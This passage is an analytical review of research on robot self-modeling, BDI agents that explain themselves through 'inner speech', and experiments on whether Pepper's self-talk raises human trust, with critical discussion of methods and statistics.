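The researchers simulated a person's command by setting NAO's goal in the program. They did not measure anyone's trust in the robot, and they reported neither the number of runs nor a success rate. The trial therefore shows that a robot can say why it has stopped, but not that people trust it more when it does. The researchers left two abilities for later: replanning, and asking for help when a request goes beyond what the robot knows. The trial did use a real robot, whereas most BDI applications in robotics are still confined to simulation, according to *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery*, which presents a Jason robot for a university's tunnels.

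The group expects people to trust the robot more because the robot, as trustee, gives them the means to judge its reliability. In earlier computational models, the trustor estimates reliability from past interactions or reputation. The group's approach would help with a new robot that has no record. But a person who hears three times in one morning that the box has fallen may well trust the robot less, and would be right to. A robot that provides the evidence about itself can also mislead anyone who has no other way to check it.

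### A part that Pepper had no concept for

A robot can give reasons only in terms of concepts it has. Chella describes how Pepper, another humanoid robot, added a concept for a part of itself. Pepper's hierarchy of concepts already included some of its parts, such as its battery, camera and memory, but not its CPU, the central processor. The researchers forced Pepper's diagnostic software to report a hardware fault and named the faulty part "cpu".

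Pepper first compared this name with the label of every concept it had, using the formula

similarity = 0.7 × spelling + 0.3 × meaning

The spelling score measures how closely the letters match. The meaning score depends on how close the two words are in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. If the best match scores above 0.9, the robot treats the new item as an example of a concept it already has. Otherwise it creates a new concept. Chella's group set the weights and the threshold by experiment.

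With these values, spelling matters most. Even a word with a perfect meaning score of 1 needs a spelling score above (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 0.86, to count as known. "CPU" and "processor" mean nearly the same thing to an engineer, but they are spelled so differently that Pepper was bound to treat the CPU as new.

Pepper then ranked the possible places for CPU in the hierarchy, using a statistical method adapted from research on grammar. The method gives higher scores to concepts closer in meaning to the new word. Processor scored highest at 0.04662, followed by Camera at 0.03195 and Memory at 0.01704, so Pepper added CPU as a kind of processor.

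The scores are useful only for ranking. Processor scored about one and a half times as high as Camera, and Chella gives no minimum score below which the robot should leave a word unplaced or ask someone. In other tests, the method sensibly put Linux under Software and a frog under Animal, but it also put voltage under Energy, even though voltage is not a kind of energy. Chella reports that domain experts validated the results but gives no overall success rate.

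Chella presents the experiment as a first step towards self-repair, because a robot that classifies its CPU as a processor could look for a replacement among spare processors. Nothing was broken, and Pepper did not look for a replacement. If its only CPU had failed, Pepper could not have run the classification program.

### "Self-modeling" and "self-consciousness"

Pepper checks whether it already has a concept, which Chella calls a form of introspection and attributes to the robot's self-consciousness. But Pepper would follow the same procedure for a frog, and Chella writes that it makes no difference whether the new item belongs to the robot or to its surroundings. Pepper is checking a database, which may or may not include facts about the robot.

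The wording also varies for NAO. The workshop paper by Castelfranchi and colleagues and Chella's Air Force report contain the same formulas and essentially the same five plans, but "self-modeling" in the paper becomes "self-consciousness" in the report. Lanza's thesis, two years later, uses "self-modeling". The change in name reflects no difference in the robot, which compares two numbers and speaks a stored sentence in either case. Manzotti and Chella had objected only a year earlier to researchers who build something familiar and then call it consciousness, and their objection applies here. "Self-modeling" is the better term because it describes what the designers built.

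### Models that let a robot carry on

NAO's model helps it tell a person about a problem. Other researchers have used similar models to let a machine work around problems without help.

Hernández, Bermejo-Alonso and Sanz (2018), in *A self-adaptation framework based on functional knowledge for augmented autonomy in robots*, gave a wheeled patrol robot a model of which components served which functions, and alternative designs for some functions. When the laser scanner failed permanently, a supervising program tried to restart it. When the restart failed, the program traced the consequences upwards from the missing scan to the robot's ability to locate itself, and then to navigation as a whole. It then switched to a design that used a depth camera and a compass.

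Over six trials in each condition, the robot took an average of 177.2 seconds to complete its route with the laser and 379.0 seconds with the camera-based design. When the laser failed and the program switched designs, the average was 256.2 seconds, including 11.4 seconds for the switch. This is much better evidence than the NAO trial that a self-model can help a robot do its job. However, the engineers had to design the alternatives in advance, and Hernández and colleagues acknowledge that their program handles only faults inside the robot, so it would not detect smoke in front of the camera, for example. The assignment tree contains similar links from actions up to goals, and the first design step allows for alternative subgoals, so the Palermo group could have used the tree in much the same way.

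The NAO plans are also built on the assumption that an action's effects never change. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, drops this assumption. Its BDI agents store the expected effects of each action and log what happens. Suppose the move from point 0 to point 1 keeps ending at point 3 because of an obstacle. After a set number of failures, the agent rewrites its description of the move to match the log, giving more weight to recent entries. A planner then patches the plan, in this case by adding a move from 3 to 1.

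Stringer and colleagues tested this on a patrol of five points, with ten runs for each setting. When each additional route had only a 10% chance of being available, the agent patched its plan in three of the ten runs. With every route available, it succeeded in all ten. The method depends on accurate perception, because an agent that misjudges its position will learn a false description. As in the group's 2009 work, the method compares expected and actual results, here to correct the agent's knowledge of its own actions.

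The kind of replanning that the 2019 paper postponed is now an active topic for BDI robots. Da Silva, Santos and colleagues, in *A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents*, propose a design for robot teams that plan continuously to adapt to failures. Ordinary code can also detect faults and reassign work, so a comparison is needed to show that the BDI approach helps. In 2025, researchers compared a team of robots controlled by Jason with an equivalent Python program. When they simulated the failure of a navigation agent, the Jason system detected it, interrupted the affected tasks and redistributed the goals among the remaining agents. A comparable test for NAO would run the box-carrying task with and without the assignment tree and count how often the robot identified the right cause.

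## Designing a human-robot team in which the robot explains itself

In the box trial, NAO explained itself only when it could not go on. A robot in a team also has to choose which part of the work to do, ideally in a way its human teammate can understand. In 2018 and 2019, Chella, Seidita and Lanza designed COAHRT (COgnitive Architecture for Human-Robot Teaming) for this purpose. It is a plan of the robot's main software modules and how information passes between them.

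In his Air Force report, Chella illustrates the kind of teamwork he and Seidita wanted with two people caring for a disabled patient. Each carer has assigned tasks, but when the patient spills a glass of water during a meal, neither has been assigned to clean the patient or pick up the glass. One carer starts cleaning the patient, so the other picks up the glass.

This is the hardest of the three cases Lanza distinguishes, and Chella thinks it is the only one that needs a new decision cycle. A robot in a carer's place would have to notice an unassigned job, consider what its teammate is doing and decide whether to step in.

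### Predicting the result before acting

COAHRT's anticipation module predicts the state of the world after a possible action and compares that prediction with the robot's goal. This differs from the perception loop, which compares a prediction with what happened. If the predicted result is acceptable, the robot acts. Otherwise it turns to a queue of other possible situations. The designers also want the module to predict what teammates will do.

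The motivation module stores information about the robot's inner state, including its emotional state and how much it trusts its teammates and itself. Chella uses "beliefs" for the outside world, "motivations" for this inner state, and "situation" for both together.

The extended Jason cycle works roughly like this:

1. The agent updates its motivations along with its beliefs.
2. It selects an event, taking into account its motivations and the queue of situations.
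3. It finds the plans that fit the event, as in ordinary Jason.
4. Instead of a single intention, it produces a list of situations it could bring about.
5. It carries out one of them and returns the rest to the queue for the next choice of event.

If the person reaches for the fork that the table-laying robot is about to fetch, the robot predicts that the fork will be gone when it arrives, so it moves to the next situation in the queue, in which it has placed a glass.

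This makes the robot more flexible, but it still needs suitable actions to choose from. Seidita and Chella later describe anticipation as simulating an action that the designers supplied. The robot could decide to pick up the spilled glass, but only if someone had already programmed it to pick up glasses. Chella also gives no rule for how much weight to give a motivation, such as how little the robot must trust a teammate before it does the job itself. He describes the new functions and program classes in detail but reports no trial comparing the extended cycle with ordinary Jason.

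### An agent that sends itself messages

People often talk themselves through a task. Psychologists call this inner speech, and *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* (Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of it as the subjective experience of language without audible speech. The Palermo robots have "inner speech" in a different sense, since they talk to themselves aloud so that a teammate can listen. When applied to these robots, the term implies nothing about whether they have experiences.

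In *Can agents talk about what they are doing?* (2022), Seidita, Lanza and colleagues built this into Jason through a function called rehearsal. For each action, the agent checks the conditions that should hold before and after it. It then rehearses the action using its goals and the beliefs tied to that action, updates its beliefs and goals with the result, and produces a justification. Rehearsal is meant to cover the whole action from its selection onwards, whereas their earlier justification function covered only the outcome.

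To rehearse, the agent sends a message to itself. Jason agents already exchange messages that add beliefs to the receiver or remove them, so the programmer only has to make the sender and the receiver the same agent. For the table, two plans might look like this:

```
+!choose_item : on_table(fork) & not next(glass)
   <- say("The fork is in place, so the glass comes next.");
      .my_name(Me);
      .send(Me, tell, next(glass));
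      !choose_item.

+!choose_item : next(glass)
   <- !place(glass).
```

When the robot sees the fork on the table, it speaks the sentence and sends itself a message that the glass is next. It reads the message, gains that belief and chooses a plan again. This time the second plan applies, and the robot places the glass.

The programmer could have added the same belief without a message, using one instruction, `+next(glass)`. Sending a message records where the belief came from and gives the programmer a natural place to produce a sentence for the teammate, but it adds no new evidence. If the robot has mistaken a spoon for the fork, it will tell itself that the fork is in place and continue.

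Seidita and colleagues tried rehearsal on an adapted Jason teaching example, in which three simulated collector agents search a grid for materials and bring them to a builder that needs at most five of each type. In the original program, the builder alone decided what to collect, but the researchers moved some of this control to the collectors to give them something to reason about. A collector that finds a material sends itself a message that the material is needed, unless the builder already has enough. When the builder announces that it has enough, the collector messages itself to drop the outdated beliefs. The messages appeared on a console. The example shows that an agent can change its behaviour by messaging itself, but it involved no robot and no human teammate.

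Seidita and Chella have also proposed using rehearsal for ethical decisions, an initial hypothesis they presented in a December 2023 paper. They build on the philosopher John Sullins's idea of artificial phronesis, a machine counterpart of practical wisdom. One agent would identify the ethical problem, and another would look for similar cases in databases or consult people. Once the two agreed, a planning agent would choose what to do and possibly simulate it first. The robot would rehearse its actions and revise its beliefs in light of ethical norms. A robot assisting a doctor, for instance, could suggest an action and give an ethical reason for it, which might prompt the doctor to reconsider. Seidita and Chella report no test of the proposal. *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots* (2025), by Pipitone, Irene Seidita (not Valeria) and colleagues including Chella, reports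 promising preliminary results on robots whose inner speech helps people make ethical decisions.

### Starting from the team's goal

Designers of an agent that can talk about its actions must still decide what it should do and know. In 2023, Seidita, Sabella and Chella set out a method for this in *Agents Showing Self-Disclosure. A Preliminary Methodological Approach*. They want the robot to explain its actions and to practise self-disclosure, which means volunteering information about its abilities, intentions and limits. For example, a robot might explain an action by saying "I put the fork on the left because etiquette requires it" and disclose a limit by saying "I can't lift the serving dish." The disclosure is most useful before anyone has asked the robot to lift the dish.

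Seidita and colleagues adapted older methods such as GAIA, SODA and TROPOS because designers using them typically divide a goal into subgoals, give these to different agents, and define an organisation that regulates how the agents behave. In a human-robot team, they argue, everyone shares a single goal. Designers may still break it down, but only to give parts to separate teams or to reach goals small enough for a single action. The person and the robot are peers, and neither has finished until the whole table is laid.

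A shared goal gives the robot a reason to help when a teammate falls behind. If laying the cutlery were the robot's own subgoal, it could lay the last spoon and stop while the person was still struggling with the plates. But Seidita and colleagues give no example of a team that an older method handled badly, and a designer using GAIA could presumably write a rule telling agents to help each other.

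Their method goes from goal to role to task to agent. PASSI's engineers group functions into agents in the first phase, whereas here the designers choose the agent last, after they know what the role requires. This suits a team, because either the person or the robot might take a role such as "places the glasses". The method has five phases, and for the table they might produce something like this:

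| Phase | What the designers do | Table-laying team |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | Describe what the system must do and analyse the knowledge it needs | The shared goal is a table laid according to etiquette; the team needs to know the dishes, positions and rules |
| Team design | Identify the roles, their tasks and the knowledge each task requires, then the agents | One role places glasses; its tasks include finding and gripping one, which requires knowing the gripper's width |
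| Team implementation | Turn the design into artifacts, plans and rules | The glass becomes an artifact, placing it becomes a plan, and "glasses go top right" becomes a rule |
| System implementation | Settle how the agents will run in the robotic system | One agent controls the arm and another the speech |
| Testing | Check that the interactions go as intended | A person asks for the knife on the wrong side, and the robot should object and say why |

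Each activity produces a document. Designers turn the general model into one made of Jason and CArtAgO elements, and then into code.

The method is unfinished. Seidita and colleagues detail the activities only for the first two phases and leave a full description, in a standard format, for later. No phase is specifically for deciding what the robot should volunteer, although people would soon tire of a robot that announced every limit. In 2025, another group studied a related question by asking people online when they would want a kitchen-cleaning robot to explain itself. The group then wrote algorithms in Jason that detect when a surprising action calls for an explanation and build one.

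Seidita and colleagues also derived the method from their experience with table-setting, which they call a very simple scenario. That task can illustrate the method but can't show whether it works for a new problem. Testing this would require designers who had not taken part in the earlier projects to use the method on a different task, such as helping a nurse prepare a trolley.

### Pepper's self-talk and people's trust

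The group had already used table-setting to study whether people trust a robot more when it talks to itself. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021), 27 volunteers each laid a virtual table with a robot, using a tablet because of the pandemic. They could drag the items themselves or ask the robot to place them. The session lasted about 15 minutes. They filled in questionnaires before the session and again 15 days after the first set.

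If a volunteer asked for the knife to the left of the plate, the robot first asked itself aloud whether the person didn't know the rule or was testing it. It then asked whether the person really wanted to break the rule. If the person said yes, it told itself "I don't want to disappoint him" and complied. The robot used a different voice and coloured lights for its self-talk, so that people could tell it apart from speech addressed to them.

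Average trust rose from 65.70 to 68.91 on a scale of 0 to 100, which was barely statistically significant. The volunteers also rated the robot as more humanlike, animated and intelligent, but no safer. The researchers mark the rise in likeability as significant too, but its test statistic was 1.40, below the roughly 2.06 needed for a group of 27. They had planned a comparison group using a robot without self-talk, but the pandemic delayed it. They acknowledge that without this group they could not tell whether the self-talk raised trust or whether people just came to like the robot more after meeting it.

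*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, answers this much better. It had 51 participants, none of whom had met a robot in person before. Of these, 33 worked with a Pepper robot that talked to itself and 18 with a Pepper that gave only formal, factual feedback. The p-value in the table is the probability that the two groups' changes would differ by at least this much if the self-talk had no effect.

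| Measure | With self-talk, before and after | Without self-talk, before and after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 65.58 → 74.48 | 67.78 → 76.41 | 0.94 |
| Humanlikeness (1–5) | 2.67 → 3.28 | 2.78 → 2.98 | 0.11 |
| Animacy (1–5) | 3.20 → 3.76 | 3.46 → 3.51 | 0.02 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.07 → 4.29 | 4.03 → 4.10 | 0.43 |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.89 → 4.18 | 4.16 → 4.02 | 0.04 |
| Safety (1–5) | 3.91 → 3.97 | 3.98 → 3.98 | 0.81 |

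Trust rose by almost nine points in both groups, so the self-talk made no detectable difference. Pipitone and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting Pepper may have hidden a small effect, and that the task posed no risk to the participants. The groups were also small, and going by the published averages and spreads, self-talk could have raised or lowered trust by about six points without the experiment detecting it. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, but many in the comparison group dropped out after the first questionnaire, which weakens the comparison.

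The effects on animacy and intelligence are also tentative, because the researchers tested six measures and neither effect would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

The two papers' trust figures are hard to reconcile. The averages before the session, and most of those after it, are nearly the same for the 27 volunteers and the 33 people in the later self-talk group, so the 27 were probably among the 33. But trust after the session averaged 68.91 in the first paper and 74.48 in the second, and the six additional people would have had to average about 99.5 out of 100 to produce that difference. Perhaps the researchers scored the second trust questionnaire differently, but they don't explain the change. The comparison between the two groups may still be sound if the researchers scored both groups the same way.

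Seidita and colleagues nevertheless write in the method paper that their studies demonstrated a significant increase in trust. They cite the 2021 experiment and the article by Geraci and colleagues, who report no experiment and call their own discussion speculative. They don't cite the journal version, although it had already appeared. Seidita and Chella co-wrote that version, which found no such effect of self-talk.

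Neither experiment tests the design method. Seidita and colleagues say that the trust studies did not use agent technology and that the robot's speech was "a little static". Pepper's program gave each event on the tablet a number and looked up the matching sentence, so that every participant would hear the same words. This was sensible for a psychology experiment, but it means Pepper did not derive its explanations from beliefs, as a robot designed with the method is meant to do.

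### Greater trust and better-founded trust

Even a clear rise in trust would not necessarily be an improvement. Geraci and colleagues distinguish misuse, which is relying on a machine for more than it can do, from disuse, which is ignoring a machine that could help. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

Suppose Pepper places nearly all the cutlery correctly but gets half the glasses wrong. If it says so, a sensible teammate will leave the cutlery to Pepper and check the glasses. Her overall trust score might rise, fall or stay the same, but she would be relying on the robot more wisely. The questionnaire in the Palermo experiments measured how much people trusted the robot, but not whether their trust was justified.

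Geraci and colleagues expect inner speech to increase trust by making the robot more transparent and by making it seem more human. Transparency could help people calibrate their trust, because a robot that reveals its reasons lets them judge when to rely on it. Making the robot seem more human is riskier. They cite studies in which people trusted a more humanlike interface more than a plainer one, even though both gave the same information and were equally reliable. They also cite a study in which children trusted a robot less after learning that it lacked human psychological processes.

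Pepper's self-talk may have worked mainly in this second way. Hearing "I don't want to disappoint him" doesn't help the listener judge whether the knife is in the right place. The sentence also suggests a feeling, but the program was looking up sentences and gave no sign of having one. People rated the talkative Pepper as more intelligent after the session than before, even though the self-talk did not make it any better at laying a table. Ratings of the other Pepper fell slightly.

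A better experiment would make the robot fail at known rates on different items and count how often people accepted its mistakes or overruled its correct choices. One version could give reasons drawn from the robot's beliefs, another could make friendly remarks, and a third could give only factual feedback. If reasons help people judge when to trust the robot, people who hear them should catch more of its mistakes without overruling more of its correct choices.

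### A thousand simulated missions

Other researchers have focused on whether a team performs better. In *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming*, Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues (2026) present AdaptEASE, a framework they tried on a case study of healthcare robots. Engineers first build a formal model of a mission. They analyse it with statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of an outcome from many simulated runs, and train machine-learning models on the results. During the mission, these models quickly predict the outcome. If the predicted outcome looks unfavourable, AdaptEASE proposes a change that balances the robots' performance against the comfort of the people involved.

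Like COAHRT's anticipation module, AdaptEASE predicts outcomes. Its explanations show stakeholders which factors make the predicted outcome better or worse, whereas a Palermo robot explains to its teammate why it chose an action or failed at one.

Lestingi and colleagues optimised 1,000 mission configurations and found a statistically significant increase in estimated performance. They then tested the proposed changes with statistical model checking, which confirmed an improvement in 75% of the configurations. This evaluation is far more systematic than any the Palermo group has reported for COAHRT or the five-phase method, and the separate check is valuable because it shows how often the quick predictions were too optimistic. But the check still depends on the formal model, so if that model misrepresents how a patient reacts to a robot, both the prediction and the check can be wrong.

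The Palermo group has observed people working with a robot, and Pipitone and colleagues cite earlier work in which the inner-speech architecture made cooperation more robust. But for the trust experiments, they do not report whether people working with the Pepper that voiced its inner speech laid the table faster or made fewer mistakes.
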